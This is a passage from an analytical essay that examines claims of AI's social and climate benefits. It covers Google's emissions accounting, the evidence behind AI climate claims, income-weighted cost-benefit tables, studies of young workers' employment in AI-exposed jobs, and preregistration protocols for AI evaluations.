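Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, its water consumption by 34% and its greenhouse gas emissions by 18%. Google published these figures itself, which is evidence against the idea that it hides its environmental costs. However, they are company-wide totals and don't separate AI from the rest of its business.

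Google's summary gave more prominence to a different result. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), announced that operational emissions had fallen by 2% despite the growth in electricity use. Near the end of the post, Brandt disclosed that supply-chain emissions had risen by 25%.

The 2% fall is in market-based emissions. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, which gives a lower level of assurance than a full audit, lists 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions from purchased energy and 15.1 million tonnes of location-based emissions. Location-based emissions per unit of energy were almost the same as in 2024, so the location-based total must have grown about as fast as electricity use, by more than a third. Google can truthfully say that it matched all its electricity use with renewable purchases, even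 though the grids it relied on emitted 15 million tonnes that year to supply it.

Computer Weekly reported that the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, had accused Google of using market-based figures to obscure its real emissions. Google rejects the criticism. Market-based accounting gives companies credit for long-term contracts that can help pay for wind and solar farms that would not otherwise exist, while purely location-based accounting does not. But under yearly matching, solar power bought at midday can offset electricity used at night. Trellis reports that in 2025 Google began using certificates that match its claims hour by hour, in line with a proposed change to the international accounting rules. Publishing the market-based and location-based totals side by side would let readers see how much of a fall in reported emissions comes from purchases.

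Brandt's post also claims that nine Google products helped other people and organisations cut emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025, "roughly three times Google's own emissions". According to a footnote, this comparison counts only the Google emissions within the boundary the company set for its climate ambitions. ESG Dive reports that this boundary leaves out some food purchases and other goods and services that Google considers peripheral or hard to influence. It also allows for certificates that reduce the supply-chain total.

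| Boundary for Google's 2025 emissions | Million tonnes | Claimed savings as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Google's climate ambitions | About 14 | About 3 |
| All reported emissions, market-based | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| All reported emissions, location-based | 31.2 | 1.3 |

The claimed savings exceed Google's emissions on every row, but the margin depends heavily on what is counted. The comparison is unfair to Google in that its emissions include offices, video streaming and much else that these nine products don't need. But it also favors Google, because it counts the savings customers make with Google's products while counting only the emissions of Google and its suppliers. Brandt's post mentions no deduction for customers whose use of AI adds to emissions, such as an oil company that uses it to extract more oil.

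In *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google white paper, Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) reported claimed savings of 26 million tonnes from five products in 2024. Adding four more products would have raised the total even if no product had become more effective.

### How well companies support their climate claims

One of the nine products is Solar API, which uses AI to find roofs suitable for solar panels. In 2025 Google said that the tool would help its partners to reduce emissions by 6 million tonnes, about 6,000 times the emissions from running it. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) found from the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes was the whole saving from the solar installations, including any that people would have built without the tool. If the tool was responsible for 1% of that saving, it prevented 60,000 tonnes of emissions. That is still 60 times the 1,000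 tonnes emitted by running it, so the tool may well be worthwhile, but the published ratio would be 100 times too high.

In a report published by Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) and other campaign groups, climate and energy analyst Joshi examined 154 written claims that AI reduces emissions. Of these claims, 26% cited published academic research, 29% cited corporate publications and 36% cited no evidence. The rest cited news media, non-profits, institutions or unpublished papers. Joshi traced one claim in an International Energy Agency report, that AI tools can avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction, to the website of a cost-estimating company that offered no evidence for it.

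Google had also claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced this to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google was still using the figure in a policy document for the European Union in April 2025.

The percentages don't describe climate claims in general, because Joshi chose the eight sources for their prominence, and they included four from Microsoft and two chapters of the same IEA report. The count also gives each claim equal weight, although one well-supported use of AI could cut more emissions than a hundred minor ones.

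The groups that published the report campaign against fossil fuels and climate disinformation, and one of them, the Green Web Foundation, says they also commissioned it. This doesn't invalidate the count, and *NEW REPORT* (Joshi, 2026) links to the raw data so that others can check it. But Friends of the Earth went further than the evidence when it called 74% of the claims "unproven", because that figure is the share that did not cite a published paper. Whether a claim cites a paper doesn't determine whether it is true, and measurements from a power company's own meters could be better evidence than a published simulation.

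### Older machine learning and generative AI

Joshi's more important argument is that "AI" in these claims rarely means consumer generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Copilot. He classed 150 of the 154 claims as being about "traditional" AI, such as programs that forecast wind or find forests in satellite images. The four about consumer generative AI all came from a 2023 Microsoft document. One was that GitHub Copilot makes programmers up to 55% faster, which has no obvious connection with emissions.

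Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. If one kind of system produces most of the savings and another uses most of the energy, the savings can't justify the energy use, because society could have the forecasting programs without the chatbots. An account that combines both kinds of system under the word "AI" hides this choice.

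The two categories behind the 97% figure are not cleanly separated. "Traditional" includes generative models built for a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, and 17 claims too vague to classify precisely. General models may also help engineers write and improve the specialised programs, but a developer claiming this benefit would have to measure the contribution. Joshi found no example in these sources of a consumer system that had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

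### The case for large savings

The argument that AI will help the climate depends mostly on scale. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so modest improvements in power, transport and farming could outweigh all their emissions. Vahdat and colleagues cite a 2025 study led by the economist Nicholas Stern, which estimated that AI could cut emissions from power, food and transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035.

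For comparison, the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated AI's total emissions in 2025 at 33 to 80 million tonnes. Even a tenth of the study's lower estimate of the saving would be 320 million tonnes, four times the upper end of that range. AI's emissions will probably be much higher by 2035, but the saving could still exceed them even if the study greatly overestimated it.

Joshi's report can't refute such estimates because he did not examine the modelling behind them. He argues that weak examples cast doubt on models that rely on them, which is fair where a model takes its assumptions from those examples. The IEA concluded that potential reductions from AI far outweigh data centres' emissions, but only if governments and companies create the right conditions for using AI widely in the energy sector. A company that counts those reductions against its present emissions is therefore relying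 on cuts that may not happen. Other people may also bear some of the cost of data centres, for example through higher electricity bills.

Some savings have been measured, which is better evidence. Aircraft leave trails of ice cloud that warm the planet, and Google and American Airlines tested AI forecasts that help flights avoid making them. The trial covered 2,400 transatlantic flights and had a control group, which most of the other claims lack. Vahdat and colleagues report 62% less trail formation, but only among flights that successfully followed an avoidance plan. As with the mathematics programs, a buyer would need the average for all flights offered a plan, and the extra fuel they burned to avoid the trails.

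## Who gains and who loses

When a flight avoids making a contrail, the airline pays for the extra fuel and everyone else benefits from less warming. A single total doesn't show who gains and who pays. If some people lose, a developer who says that AI "benefits society" needs a rule for comparing gains with losses, and the choice of rule can determine whether the claim is true.

### The Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks tests

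Under the *Pareto test*, a change is an improvement only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any important technology passes, because a new product nearly always takes a sale or a job from somebody. A government that applied the test strictly would let anyone who stood to lose from a change block it.

The *Kaldor-Hicks test*, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, is looser. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies this test by adding up everyone's gains and losses in money and checking that the total is positive.

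Suppose an AI system affects 1,000 workers. Of these, 900 earn $60,000 a year and gain $1,000 each, while the other 100 earn $30,000 and lose $6,000 each. The gains come to $900,000 and the losses to $600,000, a net gain of $300,000. The system fails the Pareto test because some workers lose, but it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because each winner could pay $667 in compensation and keep $333.

The standard objection is that the winners rarely compensate the losers. If they did, nobody would be worse off and the change would pass the Pareto test anyway. Without compensation, 100 people have lost a fifth of their income, and knowing that someone could have made up the loss doesn't help them. Governments occasionally try to compensate losers. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance supported workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but the programme stopped approving new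 groups of workers in July 2022.

Defenders of the test reply that taxes and benefits are a cheaper way to redistribute income than blocking useful projects, and that people who lose from one change will gain from others. This defence is reasonable where a government does redistribute, but weak if the same people keep losing.

Either side could also report the results in this example selectively. The system's maker could truthfully announce that nine in ten workers gained, or that the average worker gained $300, while a union could point out, just as truthfully, that the lowest-paid workers lost 20% of their income.

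### How distributional accounting works

*Distributional accounting* puts all of these results in one table. The analyst lists the affected groups, estimates the gain or loss for each, publishes the estimates, and only then adds them up, once as plain dollars and once with weights. The usual weight reflects the idea that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one:

weight = (reference income / group income)^e

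The exponent *e* sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At e = 0 every dollar counts equally, which gives the unweighted total. At e = 1 a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. The table uses e = 1.4 and a reference income of $60,000, the median in the example.

| Group | Change per person | Plain total | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
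| 900 workers on $60,000 | +$1,000 | +$900,000 | 1.00 | +$900,000 |
| 100 workers on $30,000 | −$6,000 | −$600,000 | 2.64 | −$1,583,000 |
| All 1,000 | | +$300,000 | | −$683,000 |

The total changes sign at e = 0.585, where the weight on the poorer group is 1.5 and the two sides cancel. This break-even value is worth publishing because it lets readers who disagree about e see whether their disagreement affects the verdict. The choice of reference income changes the size of the total but not its sign, because it multiplies every weight by the same amount.

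These weights suit only small changes in income. As a worker's income falls from $30,000 to $24,000, each remaining dollar matters more to them, so the weight should rise from 2.64 to 3.61. Adjusting the weights this way for both groups, with the same e, changes the weighted total from −$683,000 to about −$958,000. The simple weight would be badly wrong for someone who loses a whole salary, so an analyst should directly compare that person's wellbeing before and after the loss.

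### Official weighting rules

The British government uses almost the same formula. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to judging public spending, divides the national median income by the group's median income and raises the result to the power of 1.3. With that exponent, the example comes to about −$577,000. Analysts must first adjust household incomes for the number of people who live on them. If they use weights, they must show the weighted and unweighted estimates together.

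The exponent is uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0 for comparing present with future benefits. The example gives −$300,000 at 1.0 and about −$797,000 at 1.5, so the result is negative across the whole range.

Federal agencies in the United States use Circular A-4 as guidance for analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised it in November 2023 to let agencies apply income weights, with an exponent of 1.4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, until OMB rescinded it in February 2025. The 2003 version, which has no such weights, then came back into force.

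Few agencies had time to try the method. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a brief from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, describes an analysis its author worked on at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024 as the first weighted one to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Opposition came from experts as well as the new administration. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), by one of the experts who reviewed the draft, reports that most of them thought the changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) also warns of problems with modelling and data.

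Health economists weight healthy years of life instead of money. In *distributional cost-effectiveness analysis*, they estimate how much health a treatment gives each group, such as residents of the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, and subtract the health that each group loses because the money can't be spent on other care. In a British case study of bowel cancer screening, Asaria, Griffin and Cookson found that a reminder sent to everybody produced more health in total than a more intensive one for deprived areas, but shared it less equally. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service, accepts such analyses as supporting evidence but does not generally require them.

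*Distributional national accounts* are estimates of how a country's total income is divided among its people. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2018) estimated that average pre-tax income per adult in the United States grew by about 60% between 1980 and 2014, while the average for the poorer half hardly changed. Other economists made different assumptions about income that does not appear on tax returns and found a much smaller rise in inequality. Even when total national income is known, estimates of who received it depend on such assumptions.

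### Which groups belong in an account of AI

The Green Book lists groups that a rise in productivity may affect: existing workers, new workers, suppliers, consumers, creditors and shareholders, and the government, through taxes. HM Treasury acknowledges that some groups may lose, but the list describes only how each might gain. An account of AI's effects would also need to include people whom employers no longer hire, firms that lose customers to AI users, and households that bear the costs of data centres.

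Gains can also pass from one group to another. If an AI system halves the time an accountant needs for a job, the accountant may gain at first, but competition may then lower fees and pass the benefit to clients. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) studies the same problem in British transport, where benefits in one market can pass into others. A faster train, for example, may end up benefiting landlords near the station. An analyst who weights a gain by the first recipient's income instead of the final recipient's can get the wrong answer.

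### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most influential evidence of losses from AI concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then divided the occupations into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

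Most of the employment gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The gap was largest in occupations where, according to usage data from Anthropic, people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work. Base pay hardly changed.

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% is not the share of young people who lost work. Exposed jobs made up about 57% of employment in this age group, and growth in other jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones. Over the same period, total employment rose in every older group, by as much as 11%. Measuring gains and losses would require following people who didn't get an exposed job and comparing what they earned elsewhere, which isn't possible with these records.

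The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison for workers aged 22–25 | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth against least exposed, to June 2026 | −18 points |
| The same, allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation | −9 points |
| The same, also allowing for interest rates and remote work | −8 points, not clearly different from zero |
| Most against least exposed fifth, 2022 to 2024, payroll records | −13 points |
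| The same years, national household survey | −2 points, not clearly different from zero |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. The difference between ADP's data and the national survey is harder to explain. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, and some young people may have found jobs at firms outside it. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ most on education, health and public administration. Recent changes to the survey's population weights may also explain some of the difference.

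The team has also changed its headline measure. Earlier versions led with estimates that adjusted for events at each firm, which showed a 13% decline and later 16%. The August 2026 version leads with a simpler measure, which gives 19%, and describes the adjusted estimates only as pointing in the same direction with varying precision. Switching to a larger and more stable figure can hide selection. But the team disclosed the switch, explained that the new measure requires no modelling choices, and applied it to the old data, which gives 15%. Readers can therefore see that the gap widened by 4 points, not by the 6 points between the 13% and 19% headline figures.

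### Studies that dispute AI's role

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, question the timing. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they found that advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, at least six months before ChatGPT came out and just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Advertisements for junior and senior posts then fell roughly in parallel. Few firms could have reorganised their work around an unreliable chatbot within months of its release.

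A general hiring freeze can look like a loss that specifically affects young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while each older group gains as many workers from the group below as it loses to ageing.

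Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reached a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance claims. The risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once their model allowed exposed jobs to respond differently to interest rates, accounting for the period after the release added almost no explanatory power. However, people who have never held a job usually can't claim, so the data miss many of the new graduates whom firms may have stopped hiring. The team partly filled this gap with LinkedIn profiles, which show that even before ChatGPT's release, graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates.

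Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the later period, because the gap in the payroll data kept growing until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the estimate, although the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may not suit office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where workers enter at a wider range of ages and the ageing effect should be weaker.

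Government records support part of each account. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) estimates that interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring where AI exposure was highest. It reports that in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

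The first part of the decline therefore probably had other causes. AI is a more plausible cause of the widening since 2024, by which time models had improved and more firms were using them, but nobody has yet measured how much AI contributed. Both sides of the dispute have commercial ties. Frank's affiliations include a Microsoft institute, and ADP helps fund the Stanford laboratory behind the payroll study. These ties are a reason to check the methods, and most of the disagreement is about methods that outsiders can examine.

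Neither the 19% gap nor stable overall employment is enough by itself to show who gains and who loses. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that unemployment since 2022 rose by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 among the least exposed. That is good evidence against mass job losses, but new entrants are too small a group to affect these figures much.

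### When less experienced workers gain most

Inside firms, AI often helps the weakest workers most. In the customer-support study that Merola and colleagues cite, agents with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and novice and less-skilled agents solved 30% more, according to SIEPR. The most skilled agents gained nothing, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes other studies in which less skilled or less experienced workers also gained more from AI. In an experiment with 453 professionals, weaker writers gained more from ChatGPT. Junior staff gained more than senior staff across three field trials with nearly 5,000 programmers, and in a trial with 300 translators, the less skilled gained about four times as much as the more skilled. Fruits and Stout use this evidence to argue against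 new regulation, but they also report the decline in entry-level employment.

These results are compatible with the payroll data, because the trials follow people who already have jobs. If novices solve 30% more problems per hour and customers have no more problems than before, a call centre needs 23% fewer novice hours. Novices who stay become more productive, and some applicants are never hired. A study of current employees would record the higher productivity but miss the applicants who weren't hired. Whether the novices who stay are better off also depends on whether higher output raises their pay.

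Weaker performers do not always gain from AI. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant, the less skilled ended up with lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it. SIEPR explains that they were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit their business. In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more from Gemini than weaker ones. An average for "less experienced users" across such different settings would be of little use.

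### Freelancers and households near data centres

The payroll study covers only full-time employees, so it leaves out freelancers, who have no employer to protect them from a sudden fall in demand. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) examines the freelance website Upwork after the release of ChatGPT and image generators. Freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than comparable freelancers in other fields, and a strong record of past work did not protect them.

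The study can't show whether they replaced the lost income elsewhere, and it predates the much more capable systems of 2026. It also covers only one side of the market, and a full account would include the fees saved by clients who now write their own copy. The translators in the trial earned more per minute because they finished sooner, but they will keep that gain only if clients don't start paying less per text.

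People who live near data centres may bear costs even if they never use AI. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of the electricity market in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one year's supply auction to existing and expected data centres. Customers pay the auction's cost through their bills. Under the example's weights, an extra $120 a year for a household with an income of $30,000 counts as much as an extra $317 for one with an income of $60,000.

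New demand can raise or lower electricity bills, depending on whether the area needs new power stations and lines, and on who pays for them. When the grid has spare capacity, a large customer can lower other customers' bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew. The whole county shares the property tax revenue, but neighbours may also put up with noise and exhaust from backup generators, a difference that a county average would hide.

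Developers often advertise the jobs a data centre will bring. Under the Green Book, British officials must normally assume that each new job goes to someone who leaves another one, so the national gain in employment is zero. The jobs may still be valuable to the town, but an account that includes them should also include the losses in the places those workers left.

### Objections to the method

The dispute over young workers shows how hard it is to attribute a loss to AI. But leaving the row blank amounts to estimating the loss at zero. An analyst could enter a range and state what it depends on, such as whether the analysis adjusts for education. The same standard has to apply to gains, so a developer can't reasonably demand a randomised trial before counting lost jobs while accepting workers' own guesses about how much time AI saves them.

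Losses may also be temporary. If the 100 workers in the example lost $6,000 for one year only, while the others gained $1,000 every year, the weighted total would turn positive after about 21 months. An account should therefore give the expected duration of each effect. For young people, though, a bad start can have lasting effects. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less and took around ten years to catch up.

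Choosing weights involves a moral judgement about how much more a dollar matters to a poor person. Using the plain total also involves one, that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Publishing both totals, with the break-even exponent, lets readers apply their own view. Weights can also favour AI, because they shrink the losses of well-paid people, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that exposed occupations have higher average incomes. If the losers in the example earned $60,000 and the winners $30,000, the same weights would turn the plain gain of $300,000 into about $1.8 million. Income is also a crude guide to need, since a graduate with a low first salary may have a rich family and high future pay.

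Finally, a developer can't see everyone its system affects. It knows its customers and their prompts, but not the applicants those customers turned away. That is a good reason not to expect one company to produce the whole table, but developers can supply parts of it that nobody else can. The payroll study needed Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude to separate jobs where AI replaces tasks from jobs where it assists people. The researchers could not test whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that cut hiring, because they couldn't see the firms' names in ADP's records. Filling that row would require linking a developer's or customer's records of AI use to payroll data without identifying individual workers.

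## Preregistration and agreed lists of outcomes

A blank row in a table of gains and losses may mean that nobody could fill it, or that the company had the figure and left it out because it was unfavourable. Readers could tell these apart more easily if the company had announced beforehand which rows it would fill, as researchers do in *preregistration*. Before they know the results, researchers publish a dated plan of the outcomes they will measure and the analysis they will run.

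### How preregistration works

Researchers often begin with a small pilot to test their questions and equipment. Before collecting data for the main study, they write the plan and submit it to a registry, a website that records the date and keeps the original version. They then run the planned analysis and publish the results, along with any departures from the plan and the reasons for them. They label the results of any other analyses *exploratory*, meaning that a later study should test them. Anyone can then compare the report with the plan, whereas Chan and colleagues needed an ethics committee's files to do this with the Danish protocols.

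Preregistration is routine in medicine. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry that opened in 2000, has over half a million entries, as Vaccaro notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). OSF Registries, which social scientists often use, has more than 100,000.

Naming a primary outcome in advance makes a lucky result much less likely. In the earlier example, a company with a useless assistant and 20 independent results had a 40% chance of at least one significant success. If it had named one of the 20 as its primary outcome, its chance of a significant success on that outcome would have been 2.5%.

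A short registration for a claim about an AI assistant might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant reduces the time that case workers spend on paperwork |
| Users | 400 case workers in four offices who have never used the assistant; a computer picks 200 at random to receive it |
| Comparator | The other 200 do the same work with their present software |
| Primary outcome | Minutes of paperwork per case worker per day in weeks 5 to 12, from work logs, including time colleagues spend checking and correcting it |
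| Other outcomes | Errors per 100 finished documents, judged by reviewers who don't know who had the assistant; score in week 12 on a test of the same work without AI |
| Model version | Version 4.2; if the supplier updates it, the trial continues and the report gives results before and after the update |
| Analysis | Difference between the averages of the two groups, counting everyone who received the assistant whether or not they used it |
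| Stopping rule | Data collection ends after 12 weeks, and nobody compares the groups before then |
| What would count against the claim | A 95% confidence interval for the time saved that includes zero, or a clear rise in errors |
| Earlier tests | Two pilots, one of which found no saving |
| Publication | All of these results within six months, whatever they show |

The stopping rule prevents the common error of ending a study as soon as the difference between groups is significant. If the assistant has no effect and the company compares the groups up to ten times at equal intervals, it will find a significant difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

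The entry on earlier tests follows Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, in which researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Without this entry, a company could try its assistant in ten offices, then register a trial only in the one where it worked best.

### Whether it has worked elsewhere

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 (8%) did.

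A comparison of two periods can't show that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart treatment had improved by 2000, which left less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out one other explanation, because the share of trials that used a placebo instead of another treatment had not changed.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared *Registered Reports* in psychology with ordinary psychology papers from the same era. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. However, researchers choose which format to use, and they may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, including attempts to replicate other people's findings. The format also combines a fixed plan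 with a promise of publication, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Registration without enforcement has a poorer record. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans or protocols. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. These results show that even prestigious journals often fail to compare an article with its plan. They don't show that registration is useless, because COMPare had no unregistered trials for comparison and could count the discrepancies only because plans existed.

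The amount of detail in the plan may matter too. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. Registered trials showed about as many signs of p-hacking as unregistered ones, but trials whose researchers had also filed a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer. A registration without such a plan may name only the topic and the main outcomes, which leaves researchers free to choose the metric, the exclusions and the statistical model later.

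None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to register, so none can prove cause and effect. Brodeur and colleagues come closest because they compared the same kind of study in the same journals and years, but careful researchers may be more likely both to write a full plan and to avoid p-hacking. The evidence supports detailed plans that somebody checks, but gives little support to registration done only as a formality.

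Readers could compare the main report of the Gemini trial in Sierra Leone with a detailed plan and see which results the report lacked. They have no such plan for OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT Enterprise users, so they can't tell what is missing.

### Protocols for evaluating AI

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) write in *Reproducibility* that publishers of AI research do not require preregistration. The NeurIPS conference did hold workshops for preregistered work in 2020 and 2021, and several groups have since proposed rules for AI evaluations.

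The most general preregistration protocol is *PREP-Eval*, from Carro, Burnell and colleagues. They criticise developers' system cards for giving little reason for the choice of benchmarks and for not disclosing whether they ran other tests on the model. Their protocol has six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators preregister at the end of the planning phase and finish by filing a report that explains every departure from the plan.

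The protocol's analysis phase is a weak point because evaluators explore the data and may adjust the analysis before they run it. Preregistration is meant to limit this freedom, so readers depend on evaluators to disclose each adjustment and on somebody to read the disclosures. Carro and colleagues also focus on evaluating AI systems rather than the people who use them. But one of their six worked examples is a customer-service agent, and they suggest that the protocol could be part of an evaluation contract. A hospital buying a note-taking tool could include it in such a contract.

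In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how model cards report tests of whether a model could help people misuse chemical or biological agents. Under one checklist item, developers report what evidence would have falsified their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance. The standard covers only how fully a developer reports a test, so a poor test can still satisfy it.

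Asking whether any result could have contradicted the claim would be just as useful for claims of benefit. OpenAI's chart of weekly time savings had no category for people who lost time. If the survey offered only the categories in the chart, no reply could have contradicted the claim that ChatGPT saves time.

On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). It describes voluntary practices for setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed in March, but NIST does not seem to have published a final version. In July, *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, still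 linked to the January draft.

The international guide covers only tests that a computer can mark, and excludes both the interpretation of results and studies of how AI affects people's performance. It includes a useful warning that automated marking can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. That would favour outcomes like drafting speed over outcomes like a worker's skill.

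Most of these rules therefore concern what a model can do or what harm it might cause. Studies of how AI changes people's performance, known as *uplift studies*, are closer to benefit claims. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, offers 33 guidelines for such trials, drawing on medicine, economics and psychology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is another draft, open for comment until February 22, 2027 (SI apparently stands for superintelligence). Rules for uplift studies could apply to studies of an office assistant with few changes, since the design is the same whether or not the task is dangerous.

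### Registering against a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist when researchers write the plan. This protection fails when they measure outcomes with a language model, which they can query at any time. Suppose a researcher has a model read food diaries and judge whether people ate less after starting a diet programme. The researcher can try prompts until the programme appears to work, then register that prompt. Vaccaro shows that results can vary widely enough to allow this. Across 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways models, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

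Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their full procedure and the kinds of model that qualify, then run the procedure on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model isn't out when they register, they can't tune their prompts to it.

Thomas and colleagues ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks where the right answer was that there was no effect. In one, models had to decide which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI, although all of them dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models had to pick which of two consecutive days in 100 food logs had fewer calories, although the second day was no more likely to have fewer. The researchers counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews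 as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

When the next model ran the same procedure, 17 of 23 false effects (74%) disappeared in the review task and 32 of 44 (73%) disappeared in the food task. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment in March 2026, and six of seven false effects disappeared on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

In the published results for the food task, 24% of all usable runs gave a false effect, and after one false effect the next model gave another 27% of the time. Searching for a favourable prompt therefore brought almost no advantage, as the protocol intended. But more than a quarter of the false effects recurred in the next model, mainly because the 53% threshold was so low. A model guessing at random on each of the 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time. In the review task, false effects recurred 26%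 of the time, compared with an overall rate of 12%, so some prompts did produce false effects in one model after another.

This protocol would suit Anthropic's estimate of time savings, which relied on Claude's analysis of users' conversations. The company could register the prompt and publish whatever estimate the next model produces. Most benefit studies collect new data from people and don't need the protocol.

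The same principle could improve customer studies such as Forrester's. A vendor could commit to reporting results from the next 20 customers to sign a contract, instead of choosing which customers are interviewed.

### What registration leaves to the developer

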